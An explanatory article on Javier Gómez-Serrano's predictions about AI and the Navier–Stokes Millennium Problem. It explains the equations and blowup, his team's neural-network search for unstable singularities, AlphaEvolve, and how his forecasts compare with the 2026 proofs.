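# Javier Gómez-Serrano's predictions about AI and the Navier–Stokes Millennium Problem

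## The Navier–Stokes problem and what would count as solving it

Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematics professor at Brown University, works with Google DeepMind on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In June 2025 he told the Spanish newspaper El País that he expected a solution within five years. Other people produced a solution in September 2026 using a different kind of AI, so his forecasts can now be compared with the outcome.

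The Navier–Stokes equations date from the nineteenth century and are named after the physicists Claude-Louis Navier and George Gabriel Stokes. Engineers and scientists use them to design aircraft, forecast the weather and study blood flow. The equations describe a fluid as a continuous substance rather than as individual molecules. In Brown University's *From the Lab* (2026), Gómez-Serrano describes them as Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) translated for fluids. The open question was whether the equations always give a sensible answer, or whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time.

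### The equations, with and without friction

Charles Fefferman, a mathematician at Princeton, wrote the official description of the prize problem. In vector notation, and for a fluid that nobody can compress, the equations in Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, are:

```
∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f
∇ · u = 0
```

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and time, p is its pressure, ν (nu) is its viscosity, or internal friction, and f is an outside force.

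The term ∂u/∂t is the acceleration measured at a fixed point. The transport term, (u · ∇)u, is the acceleration a parcel of fluid undergoes because it moves to where the velocity is different. For example, a parcel of water speeds up as it drifts into a narrow stretch of river, even if the flow at every fixed point is steady. Together, the two terms give the parcel's acceleration. The transport term multiplies velocity by its own spatial derivatives, and OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* points out that this causes most of the mathematical difficulty.

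On the right-hand side, −∇p pushes fluid from high pressure towards low. The viscosity term νΔu draws the velocity at each point towards the average of the velocities around it, which smooths out differences in speed. The last term, f, is the forcing, which is any push from outside, such as gravity or a propeller. The second line of the system expresses incompressibility, which means that as much fluid enters any small region as leaves it, so a squeeze in one direction goes with a stretch in another.

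Setting the viscosity ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Such a fluid loses no energy to heat and so ought to blow up more easily, which is why many mathematicians treated the Euler equations as a warm-up. But they are not part of the Millennium Problem, and a blowup in them would not prove that a fluid with friction can blow up. Viscosity matters most at the smallest scales, as one scientist explained in Physics World's *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems*, and singularities form at those scales.

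### How a quantity becomes infinite in finite time

A blowup, or singularity, is a solution that starts smooth and in which some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. The simplest example has no fluid in it. Let a single number u grow at a rate equal to its own square, starting from 1:

```
u' = u²,  u(0) = 1,  with solution  u(t) = 1/(1 − t)
```

The solution of u' = u² that starts at 1 reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and becomes infinite at t = 1. Its first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit in before t = 1. Ordinary exponential growth (u' = u) from the same starting value reaches only about 2.7 by t = 1 and never becomes infinite, because every doubling takes the same time.

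The transport term is also quadratic, which is why there is worry about fluids. The main concern is vortex stretching, according to *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026), notes that began as an AI-cleaned transcript of a lecture by Gómez-Serrano. When a spinning column of fluid is stretched, it becomes thinner and spins faster. The spin also helps determine the velocity that stretches the column, so the spin grows at a rate roughly proportional to its square. In two dimensions the stretching term vanishes, and Olga Ladyzhenskaya proved decades ago that two-dimensional solutions stay smooth.

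Friction works against all this. Adding damping to the toy equation gives u' = u² − ku. A solution starting from 1 decays to zero if k is greater than 1 and still blows up if k is less than 1. In a real fluid equation, the damping also gets stronger at smaller scales. For a flow of speed U that varies over a distance ℓ, the transport term is about U²/ℓ and the viscosity term about νU/ℓ². Halving ℓ at fixed U doubles the first and quadruples the second. Friction will therefore prevent a singularity from forming in an ever smaller region unless the speed there grows at least as fast as 1/ℓ.

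Energy is the obvious thing that might prevent such growth, since without forcing the total kinetic energy of the fluid cannot increase. It turns out to be too weak a constraint. A region of width ℓ has a volume of about ℓ³, so the kinetic energy in it is about U²ℓ³, and with U equal to 1/ℓ that comes to just ℓ, which shrinks to nothing. An infinite speed in a vanishing region costs almost no energy. (In two dimensions the same sum gives a constant, so the energy bound has some force there.)

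Specialists call the three-dimensional equations supercritical for this reason. In *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation* (2014), Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, made this observation rigorous. He replaced the transport term with a modified one that obeys the same energy law and essentially all the same standard estimates, and proved that the modified equations can blow up. Any proof that the true equations stay smooth would therefore have to use some finer feature of them than the energy law and those estimates. The result showed why the usual methods had failed to rule out blowup, though it did not prove that the true equations blow up.

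### Fefferman's four statements

To win the prize, a mathematician has to prove one of four statements. Fefferman's wording is more technical than this table, but the content is the same.

| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | infinite space | none | every smooth starting flow has a solution that stays smooth for ever |
| B | periodic box | none | as in A |
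| C | infinite space | smooth force allowed | for some smooth starting flow and smooth force, no solution stays smooth for ever |
| D | periodic box | smooth force allowed | as in C |

In a periodic box, fluid that leaves through one face re-enters through the opposite one, so the same pattern repeats endlessly in every direction and there are no walls. Infinite space has no walls either, so none of the four statements involves a boundary. To exclude problems from far away in infinite space, Fefferman requires the starting flow and the force to fade faster than any inverse power of the distance, and a solution counts only if its total energy stays bounded.

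Here, "smooth" means that a function has derivatives of every order, with no jumps or corners in any of them. The function |x|³ looks smooth on a graph, but it is not smooth in this sense because its third derivative jumps from −6 to 6 at zero.

The value of the viscosity doesn't matter as long as it is positive, because rescaling lengths and speeds turns a blowup at one viscosity into a blowup at any other.

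Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules, a resolution in either direction is eligible for consideration, provided it completely solves the problem as officially described. At least two years must also have passed since publication, and mathematicians must generally have accepted the proof.

### Why the unforced case matters most to many mathematicians

Statements A and C could logically both be true, because A concerns only fluids with no external force, while C allows a force and requires just one example of blowup. Every unforced fluid might flow smoothly forever, even if some carefully chosen force could drive one to infinite speed. A blowup without any force would refute A and also prove C, since zero counts as a smooth force. A blowup that depends on a force would prove C but leave A undecided.

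The force needs restricting because, without limits on it, any flow that blows up can be made to solve the Navier–Stokes equations. One substitutes the flow into the equations and defines f as whatever is left over. The same method works in the toy setting. Solutions of the damped equation u' = −u + f do not blow up when f = 0, but u = 1/(1 − t) is a solution if f = 1/(1 − t)² + 1/(1 − t). This solution blows up at t = 1 because the force does.

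Requiring f to be smooth rules out the trick, because a smooth force stays finite even at the moment of blowup. The individual terms for acceleration, transport, pressure and viscosity may still become infinite, but they must cancel exactly enough to leave something smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes this as the technical challenge, because the breakdown has to develop through the fluid's own motion. Proving blowup with a smooth force is therefore a serious result. Fefferman allowed smooth forcing in order to give solvers some leeway "while retaining the heart of the problem".

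Even so, a mathematician can tailor a smooth force to the flow, unlike the force from gravity or a propeller, and the more natural question is what a fluid does by itself. Just before OpenAI's announcement, Tao treated blowup with a smooth force and blowup without one as separate goals in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026), and expected both to be within reach. OpenAI's proof of September 2026 establishes C and D with a force. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seemed eligible for the prize, but only through "a controversial loophole". The unforced result followed in November, as Tao recorded in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

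### Near misses

Several well-known blowups fall outside all four statements. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a frictionless fluid in a cylinder, with the top half spinning one way and the bottom half the other. Where the opposing flows met at the wall, the spin grew beyond what their computer could handle. Hou and Jiajie Chen proved in 2022 that this is a blowup. According to *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown*, Gómez-Serrano explained in his lecture that the result does not settle the Clay problem because it concerns the Euler equations, the fluid is in a container, and the wall is crucial to the mechanism.

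The last of these matters because, with a wall present, the wall might cause the singularity. Without one, Fefferman told Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". There is also no routine way to get from one case to the other. Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid and Gómez-Serrano's doctoral adviser, called the unbounded fluid "a completely different animal" in Quanta Magazine's *Using AI, Mathematicians Find Hidden Glitches in Fluid Equations*.

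In 2021, Tarek Elgindi proved blowup for the Euler equations in infinite space, without a wall. His starting data are rough, since the velocity has continuous first derivatives but is not smooth beyond that. The solution therefore begins with a slight irregularity instead of developing one from smooth data. Gómez-Serrano's lecture described extending the construction to smooth data as still an important open question.

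A blowup proof that uses a non-smooth force would not solve the problem, for a similar reason. By 2023 Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had proved blowup for a version of the Euler equations with such a force, but some of the singular behaviour could have come from the force itself.

A computer simulation does not count either, however convincing it looks. In 1993 Robert Kerr simulated a pair of vortex tubes spinning in opposite directions and found signs of a blowup. Hou and Ruo Li later repeated the calculation at much higher resolution and found no blowup. Mathematicians call a blowup seen in a simulation a singularity candidate until someone proves it occurs.

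### The team

Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues were looking for a breakdown, although specialists long leaned towards smoothness. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years earlier "nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes".

The core of the team is five academics who met at Princeton. Gómez-Serrano leads it with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Buckmaster and Ching-Yao Lai, who is now at Stanford, began using neural networks to search for singularities in 2021. Yongji Wang, then Lai's postdoctoral researcher, has since moved to DeepMind, and the fifth member is the mathematician Gonzalo Cao-Labora. Quanta Magazine reported that the collaboration with DeepMind had grown to more than 20 researchers by September 2025. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic wrote the unforced proof of November 2026 outside that collaboration.

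## What Gómez-Serrano said, from June 2025 to August 2026

Gómez-Serrano's five-year forecast appeared in El País on 24 June 2025, which puts the deadline in June 2030. He also spoke of a "general consensus" that the problem would be solved soon, although nobody knew by whom or how. A rival's proof by a different method would therefore fulfil the forecast.

### The El País interview

Gómez-Serrano also told El País that AI gave his team its advantage, and that about 20 people had been working on the problem discreetly for three years. That puts the start in 2022, when, according to Quanta Magazine, the mathematicians first used a neural network to find known singularities and then began working with DeepMind.

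The team was discreet about the work but did not keep it secret. In May 2025, a month before the interview, Gómez-Serrano gave a recorded lecture called "Machine Learning in PDE: Discovering New, Unstable Solutions" (PDE stands for partial differential equations, which include the fluid equations). Anyone who saw the title could have guessed what the team would publish that September.

Gómez-Serrano took three rival groups seriously, none of them from another AI company. They were led by Thomas Hou, by Tarek Elgindi and Federico Pasqualotto, and by his former adviser, Diego Córdoba, all mathematicians who had spent years on singularities. Córdoba's group used pencil and paper, while Hou relied on simulations and computer-assisted proofs, so it made sense that Gómez-Serrano thought neural networks set his team apart.

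The evidence for a general consensus is mixed. Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (June 2026) reported that when its author asked mathematicians which Millennium Problem would be solved next, they had recently begun to name Navier–Stokes, which experts had once described as centuries out of reach. Some prominent mathematicians thought a solution was close. This partly supports Gómez-Serrano, though it was published a year later. In January 2026, however, Quanta Magazine reported that mathematicians were reluctant to raise their hopes too high, despite the recent run of discoveries. "Consensus" was probably too strong a word for what may have been growing optimism among people close to the work.

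He may also have had a narrower problem in mind than the Clay Mathematics Institute's. In June 2026 a listener posted *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown*, a set of notes on one of his lectures. In them, the problem is whether a smooth starting flow can develop a singularity, without the smooth outside force that two of Fefferman's four statements allow. The lecture is undated and the notes are a paraphrase, so they are weak evidence of what he meant in 2025.

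### Hassabis's remark and the word "imminently"

Two stronger claims that circulated along with the five-year forecast were not Gómez-Serrano's. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and then its chief executive, said that the company was "close to solving" a Millennium problem, and that people would see in a year or a year and a half. The other claim came from the newspaper El País, which used the word "imminently".

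| Whose claim | Date | Who would solve what | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | January 2025 | DeepMind, a Millennium problem | a year to a year and a half, so by about July 2026 |
| Javier Gómez-Serrano | June 2025 | anyone, Navier–Stokes | within five years, so by June 2030 |
| El País | June 2025 | Gómez-Serrano and DeepMind, Navier–Stokes | "imminently" |

Hassabis's deadline falls about four years before Gómez-Serrano's. Hassabis was also talking about what one company was about to do, while Gómez-Serrano was forecasting the progress of a whole field.

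Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, a question on a website where people bet play money on future events, clearly mixes up the claims. Its creator linked to the El País article and wrote that, according to the article, a solution was "imminent". The creator then linked to a January 2025 English-language interview with Hassabis on the website of the German newspaper Die Zeit, and explained that "they" would have a solution in a year to a year and a half. This description omits the five years, changes Hassabis's "Millennium problem" to Navier–Stokes, and attributes his timetable to Gómez-Serrano's team.

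The terms of the bet followed from that reading. It would pay out only if this team published a general solution that experts accepted, and partial results would not count. If Hou or Córdoba had solved the problem in 2026, Gómez-Serrano's forecast would have come true, but the bet would still not have paid out. At some point after September 2025, traders gave the team a 13% chance. That figure reflects their judgement of the merged claim and is weak evidence of how plausible they found a solution by 2030.

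Readers also misunderstood the method. In *DeepMind and Navier Stokes*, Nguyễn (2025) shared the El País article on a forum for users of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Leni Aniva replied first, writing "I'll believe it when I see it" and asking why the team did not start with a less heavily studied problem. Nguyễn thought the article had mentioned a neural theorem prover, a program that writes formal proofs. When another member pointed out that it had not, Nguyễn attributed the mention to a different article. Jason Rute guessed that the team would use something like AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's code-writing system, to look for starting flows that seemed to blow up in simulations.

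AlphaEvolve was a separate project, which Gómez-Serrano had joined only that January. His Navier–Stokes team used physics-informed neural networks, which are small networks trained to satisfy an equation. Justin Asher came closer when he guessed on the forum that the method was specialised.

### What he said about Navier–Stokes after that

On 18 September 2025, DeepMind announced the team's results, which were new singularity candidates, most of them unstable, in equations simpler than Navier–Stokes. Google DeepMind (2025) credits 22 people, including Gómez-Serrano, which is consistent with the "20 people" in the El País interview. The phrase "new era" of computer-assisted mathematics is the company's and should not be counted among his predictions. One commenter on the Manifold question wrote that the paper was "not a solution to Navier-Stokes though".

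Gómez-Serrano's next substantial remarks appeared in Quanta Magazine in January 2026. "We are trying to isolate the technical difficulties one by one," he said. Each of the simpler equations shared a difficult feature with Navier–Stokes, such as an extra dimension or a kind of friction, and the team wanted to show that its method could handle each one. The magazine also paraphrased him as expecting the new candidates to be provable because the approximations were so precise.

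The article ends with his most pessimistic words of the period. "You may daydream, but only for a day or two," he said of the full problem. "You don't have good enough ideas. Then the daydream stops." "You" could mean himself or mathematicians in general. He was describing a lack of good enough ideas at the time, and he didn't say when they might come.

In the same article, Córdoba, a rival, said he and Luis Martínez-Zoroa believed they were close to finding a blowup for a frictionless fluid with no walls. He had worried that the DeepMind group would find one first, and was relieved to learn that its networks were not yet powerful enough. He said he would be "very proud and very happy" if his former student succeeded, and even happier if his own group did.

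In March 2026 Gómez-Serrano gave a colloquium talk at Columbia University, and Scientific American quoted it that June. He said he wanted to discover a blowup, adding, "I don't care whether it's with or without AI". He called AI "a tool that allowed me to go farther, so I used it". This is more modest than naming AI as the team's advantage, but the two are compatible, since he could think AI puts his team ahead and still care only about the theorem.

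The June article also quoted him as saying, "The natural path to Navier-Stokes would be to go through Euler." The lecture notes give the reasoning. A 1996 theorem by Nečas, Růžička and Šverák rules out the simplest self-similar blowups for a fluid with friction, so one may have to find a blowup in the Euler equations first and then show that friction is too weak near the singularity to stop it. Three mathematicians had already argued in a February 2026 preprint that this path would fail for practically every blowup with the symmetry the team assumed.

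His lecture also left open the possibility that solutions always stay smooth. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* lists a proof of this as the first of five directions for future work. The notes call AI-assisted discovery "still exploratory". They also mention numerical work that varies the number of dimensions, in which a self-similar singularity seems to appear at about 3.188 dimensions. The listener recorded this only as suggestive evidence that ordinary three-dimensional space might lie close to the boundary between smoothness and blowup.

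Gómez-Serrano's last statement before OpenAI's proof came in a profile that Brown University published on 26 August 2026. The writer paraphrases him as not expecting definitive answers "overnight". The writer also says that proving a new candidate "could take years", but doesn't attribute this estimate to anyone. It presumably reflects what Gómez-Serrano said in the interview.

He was more confident when he spoke about what the team had already done. For the simpler equations, he said, the AI approach was "more successful in detecting candidates than any traditional method used before". This claim, about finding candidates in related equations, is the most specific version he gave of the advantage he had described to El País. He also joked that "there are far easier ways to make a million dollars" than winning the prize.

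### AlphaEvolve and AI in general

Much of what Gómez-Serrano said about AI in these interviews concerned AlphaEvolve, which has little to do with fluids. DeepMind announced it on 14 May 2025. He told the Centre de Recerca Matemàtica, a research institute in Barcelona, that he already knew the DeepMind researchers from the Navier–Stokes work and had started on AlphaEvolve at the end of January 2025. The mathematician Terence Tao was also involved.

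AlphaEvolve searches for mathematical objects by rewriting programs. A person supplies a starting program and a way of scoring what it produces. Google's language model Gemini then makes many small changes to the program, or "generates the mutated code," as Gómez-Serrano put it to Brown University. The system runs and scores each version, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round.

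The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. In 11 dimensions it is unknown, but AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, which a computer can check directly. The arrangement proves that the kissing number is at least 593, but doesn't rule out 594. The method suits problems like this, where a better example counts as progress and a program can measure the improvement, but a proof that a fluid equation breaks down is harder to score.

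In the later, much broader study, Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. According to Brown, the system independently found the best-known solution to most of them and improved on it for a few. The paper was due to appear in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

The speed impressed him most. The team would start the system in the morning and have a new solution the next day. He said they had been "solving or making progress on about one problem every other day". At that rate, 67 problems would take about four and a half months. He said this had been the pace eight months earlier and called it "fairly slow compared to now".

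In the Barcelona interview he had predicted something like this. He thought AI assistants would change how at least some mathematicians work, and would deliver "results that now take one or two years in just a few days". He expected the effect to come first in concrete, quantitative fields, since computers handle numbers more easily than abstract ideas such as groups (the algebraic structures that describe symmetry). But he added that "we don't really know where the boundary will be".

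He also cautioned that when the system finds a solution with hidden structure, mathematicians still have to work out what the structure is and why it helps. "That's something we still don't fully grasp," he told the Barcelona institute. He said no one yet knew how to get the most insight out of such systems for the least computing power. He rejected the idea of a contest between people and machines, and according to the Brown profile, he insisted that people must still check the output rigorously.

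Gómez-Serrano declined to tell El País when AI would match the best mathematicians, but said he hoped AI would change the world for the better. He advised young mathematicians to keep an open mind, because they had a chance to help decide how mathematics would be done. In August 2026 he acknowledged that some people find AI threatening, but said he was "super excited".

### Whether he became more cautious

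In June 2025 Gómez-Serrano gave a timeline of five years for Navier–Stokes, which meant 2030, and none of the later articles contains a new date from him. His later remarks, first of a daydream that stops and then of nothing "overnight", seem less optimistic, but mostly because the questions were different. El País was writing about the race for the prize, so it was natural to ask for a date. Quanta was writing about singularities in simpler equations, and the Columbia remark was about tools.

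The later remarks are also compatible with the original forecast. In August 2026 almost four of the five years remained, so a proof that "could take years" could still come in time. He had already said in June 2025 that nobody knew how the problem would be solved. His remark in January 2026 that the ideas were not good enough was much the same admission, put more pessimistically.

A better reason to doubt that his own route would have fitted into five years is that Hou and Luo's candidate took nine years to become a theorem. At that pace, a Navier–Stokes candidate found on the day of the El País interview would have become a theorem in 2034, and the team did not yet have a candidate even for a frictionless fluid without walls. He was counting on more precise candidates to shorten the wait. Any doubts he had about the timetable did not appear in print.

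He became, if anything, bolder about AI. In Barcelona in 2025, he made a prediction for "part of the community". In August 2026, he was describing a pace that his own team had already exceeded.

The Brown profile was out of date in one respect when it appeared, because it describes only the neural-network search. Scientific American reported in September 2026 that Gómez-Serrano's co-leader, Tristan Buckmaster, had taken up Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach about a year earlier, working with Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's language models. By Buckmaster's account, they proved that the Euler equations can blow up on 15 August, eleven days before Brown published the profile.

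## The neural-network search and the doubts about it

The AI advantage Gómez-Serrano claimed for his team was a method of searching for blowups with small neural networks. The team tested it on a blowup that Hou and Luo found in 2013, at the wall of a cylinder, by simulating the flow in small time steps.

"The graveyards are strewn with alleged singular solutions of 3D Euler," Fefferman told Quanta Magazine, but Hou and Chen's 2022 proof confirmed this one. They rescaled the flow so that the blowup appeared to stand still, computed an approximation of the resulting shape, and proved that the true flow stays close to that shape until the blowup.

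### Turning a moving blowup into a fixed shape

The rescaling works because the blowup is very nearly self-similar, meaning that it keeps the same shape at ever smaller scales. Three mathematicians who later criticised the team's plan, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *On putative self-similarity for incompressible 3D Euler*, write such a blowup as:

```
ω(x, t) = (T − t)⁻¹ Ω(y),   where y = x / (T − t)^γ
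```

Here ω is the vorticity, a measure of how fast the fluid spins around a point, T is the blowup time, x is the position relative to the blowup point, and Ω is the fixed shape, or profile. As the remaining time T − t approaches zero, the factor in front makes the vorticity grow. The similarity exponent γ determines how fast the pattern shrinks.

*Analytic finite-rank corrections for singularly weighted estimates in a computer-assisted proof* (2026) gives γ as about 2.92 for the blowup in the cylinder. Each time T − t falls to a tenth, the vorticity grows tenfold and the pattern shrinks by a factor of about 830. Speed scales as (T − t)^(γ−1), so it stays finite when γ is above 1, even though the vorticity becomes infinite.

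The toy equation u' = u² shows the idea in its simplest form, since multiplying its solution 1/(1 − t) by (1 − t) gives 1 at every moment. For the Euler equations, substituting the self-similar form gives an equation for the profile alone, in which U is the velocity that goes with Ω:

```
Ω + γ(y · ∇)Ω + (U · ∇)Ω = (Ω · ∇)U
```

The profile equation does not involve time, which matters most for unstable blowups. A simulation of an unstable blowup has to start from exactly the right flow, and every rounding error then pushes the simulated fluid further from the blowup. Tristan Buckmaster compared this to balancing a pen on its tip in the wind. The profile equation has no time steps in which an error could grow. "There's no time, so you don't care that it's unstable," he told Quanta Magazine.

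### How the network finds the profile

Training a physics-informed neural network (PINN) means adjusting its many internal numbers until it satisfies the equation, without data from experiments or simulations. In 2022 Yongji Wang, Ching-Yao Lai, Gómez-Serrano and Buckmaster used one to find the profile of the Hou–Luo blowup, shortly before Chen and Hou proved that the blowup was real. The network also recovered an unstable candidate that Jens Eggers and Marco Fontelos had found in 2019 in a one-dimensional model. The network's errors, about one part in a thousand for the Hou–Luo problem, were too large for a proof.

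The team then spent three years improving the method with DeepMind. Wang, Bennani and colleagues described the result in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025). Their networks are tiny by current standards, with a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of adjustable numbers.

The profile extends to infinity, so the team first switches to coordinates that squeeze the infinite region into a finite one. It then builds known properties of the profile into the formula. In one problem, the vorticity has to change sign from left to right and fade at a known rate far away. The team multiplies the network's output by one factor that changes sign and another that fades, so the network only has to supply the rest.

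The team trains the network by inserting its current profile into the equation at many sample points and measuring the residual, which is the amount by which the equation fails to hold. They then adjust the network to make the residual and its derivatives smaller, sampling more heavily where the residual is large. A profile that is zero everywhere would also satisfy the equation, so the team rules it out by fixing the profile's value at a chosen point.

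The search must also find γ, because smooth profiles seem to exist only at isolated values. For stable blowups, the team could treat γ as one more adjustable number. This was unreliable for unstable blowups, so the team sometimes calculated γ by requiring the profile to be smooth at the origin. It also trained networks with γ fixed, examined the residual near the origin, and moved γ towards the value where that residual would vanish.

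Standard training methods stalled too early. A Gauss–Newton optimiser, which uses the error's curvature as well as its slope, reduced the largest residual to about 10⁻⁸ in roughly three hours on one A100 graphics chip. For some solutions, the team trained a second network on the remaining error and added its output to the original network's. In the one-dimensional model, this reduced the residual to about 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic.

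A computer-assisted proof must still show that an exact solution exists near the approximate one, because a small residual alone does not guarantee this. The proof uses intervals that are certain to contain the true numbers, so rounding errors cannot invalidate it. In a follow-up paper, *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks*, Wang, Léger and colleagues (2025) trained the same network several times from different random starting points. Each run ended with a residual of about 10⁻⁶, but the solutions differed from one another by about 10⁻⁴, and by more where they were steepest. Changing how the training weighted errors reduced these differences to about 10⁻⁸.

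### The candidates of September 2025

Wang, Bennani and colleagues searched three sets of equations:

| Equations | What they describe | Stable candidates | Unstable candidates | γ | Largest residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Córdoba–Córdoba–Fontelos (CCF) | a one-dimensional model of a fluid | 1, already known | 2, one of them new | about 1.61 and 1.47 for the unstable ones | 10⁻¹³, but 10⁻⁷ for the new one |
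| Incompressible porous media | fluid seeping through soil or rock, in two dimensions with a wall | 1, new | 3, all new | from about 2.03 (stable) down to about 1.23 | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Boussinesq | a two-dimensional fluid with a wall, closely analogous to the Euler equations in a cylinder | 1, already proved | 3, all new | about 2.92 (stable), 2.40, 2.25 and 2.19 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

None of these is a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, or of the Euler equations in infinite space. The new ones were singularity candidates when the team announced them. The team also found a possible fourth unstable candidate for the Boussinesq equations but could not compute it accurately enough to confirm it. This probably explains why Quanta Magazine counted four.

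As a check, the team looked for each solution's unstable directions, the ways a small disturbance could push it off its path to blowup. The least unstable candidate in each family had one, the next had two, and so on. This pattern suggests that the search did not skip any solutions within the range of γ it covered, at least among those with the same symmetry.

The exponents also followed a pattern. With n unstable directions, the team's fitted rules are approximately:

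```
Boussinesq:     γ = 2 + 1/(1.42n + 1.09)
porous media:   γ = 1 + 1/(1.15n + 0.97)
```

The paper uses λ = γ − 1. Most of the porous-media and Boussinesq values in the table come from these rules, which also give a starting point for finding the next candidate. For porous media with n = 4, the rule gives γ of about 1.18, and Wang, Léger and colleagues found a candidate near 1.20. They also revised the new CCF exponent from 1.4703 to 1.4713 and reduced its residual to 10⁻¹³.

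Wang and Blackwell (2025) compared the largest errors to an error of a few centimetres in the Earth's diameter in DeepMind's announcement, *Discovering new solutions to century-old problems in fluid dynamics*. The comparison is a little generous, since 10⁻⁷ of the Earth's diameter is more than a metre, but the precision was still far better than in 2022. Eva Miranda, a mathematician at the Polytechnic University of Catalonia, called it "remarkable" and told Quanta Magazine that the solutions could realistically serve as starting points for computer-assisted proofs.

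Those proofs have been slow to appear. The September 2025 paper mentions a rigorous proof for the CCF model, based on the candidate with one unstable direction, but lists it as a manuscript in preparation. The same month, *Nonuniqueness of Leray-Hopf solutions to the unforced incompressible 3D Navier-Stokes Equation* (2025) noted that the profiles found by neural networks did not yet have a computer-assisted proof. The new candidates were still unproved in January 2026, and no proof seems to have been published since.

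Mathematicians have since shown by other means that the porous-media equation can blow up. The construction in *Finite-time blowup for 2D unforced IPM* (2026) draws on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, not on the neural-network candidates. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) also covers the case of smooth starting data with no outside force.

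### Whether a frictionless blowup can survive friction

The team studied fluids with walls partly as practice. Wang, Bennani and colleagues describe one proposed route to the Clay problem, which is to find a series of Euler blowups in infinite space, each with more unstable directions and a smaller γ than the last. At some point friction might become weak enough to treat as a small error. This had already worked for compressible fluids such as air, and Buckmaster, Gonzalo Cao-Labora and Gómez-Serrano contributed to that work.

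How small γ must be follows from the self-similar form. The terms that drive the blowup grow like (T − t)⁻². The viscosity term grows like (T − t)^(−1−2γ), because it involves dividing by the square of a length that shrinks like (T − t)^γ. Relative to the driving terms, friction therefore carries the factor:

```
(T − t)^(1 − 2γ)
```

When T − t is 10⁻⁶, this factor is about 0.06 for γ = 0.4 and about 16 for γ = 0.6. For γ = 0.5 it is always 1. An Euler blowup therefore carries over in this way only if γ is less than 1/2. For the Boussinesq candidate, with γ near 2.19, the factor at that time is about 10²⁰. Finding more unstable members of that family would not help, because γ never falls below 2 under the fitted rule.

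The CCF candidates passed an easier version of this test. Mathematicians can add friction to that model, with a strength that depends on a number α, where α = 2 corresponds to ordinary viscosity. A blowup should survive if α is below 1/γ. The new candidate raised this limit from about 0.62 to about 0.68, which was progress on an open question about the model but well short of 2.

γ can't be less than 2/5, because the kinetic energy in the shrinking region scales as (T − t)^(5γ−2) and would otherwise become infinite. The plan therefore needed an Euler blowup with γ between 0.4 and 0.5. Constantin and colleagues gave a rigorous version of the energy argument in February 2026.

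They then proved that no such blowup exists in the setting where most people were looking. Their theorem covers axisymmetric flows in infinite space that are exactly self-similar, have a velocity profile with two continuous derivatives, and fade at the expected rate far from the centre. For these flows, γ is at least 1/2.

The proof depends on circulation, which for a ring of fluid around the axis is the swirling speed multiplied by the ring's length. A frictionless fluid carries circulation along unchanged, but in a self-similar blowup it scales as (T − t)^(2γ−1), which grows without limit if γ is less than 1/2. Constantin and colleagues traced each ring backwards and showed that these two facts are compatible only if there is no swirl. A similar argument then shows that the rest of the vorticity is also zero, so no such blowup can occur.

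Without axisymmetry, they proved the same bound under an additional "outgoing" assumption, which means roughly that the rescaled flow must not pull nearby fluid in wherever it comes to rest. They write that in this case the approach of reaching Navier–Stokes through self-similar Euler solutions "must fail". They attribute that approach to two papers Gómez-Serrano co-wrote, the 2022 neural-network paper (published in 2023) and *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*.

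The February theorem does not rule out Euler blowups with γ of 1/2 or more, flows that are neither axisymmetric nor outgoing, or blowups that change shape as they shrink. It also does not rule out a Navier–Stokes blowup in which friction plays an essential part. Scientific American reported that practically no axisymmetric Euler blowup would survive friction, a broader claim than the theorem, which covers only self-similar blowups.

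In September 2026, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) closed part of this gap in *Regularity for axisymmetric Navier-Stokes with an Euler length*. They worked directly with the Navier–Stokes equations, without forcing or assuming self-similarity. They considered axisymmetric flows concentrating in a region that shrinks slowly enough for friction to become negligible, and proved that such a flow cannot blow up if the rescaled velocity and its second derivatives stay bounded. They do not know how to prove this without axisymmetry when γ is between 2/5 and 1/2. They also extended their February theorem to rougher profiles.

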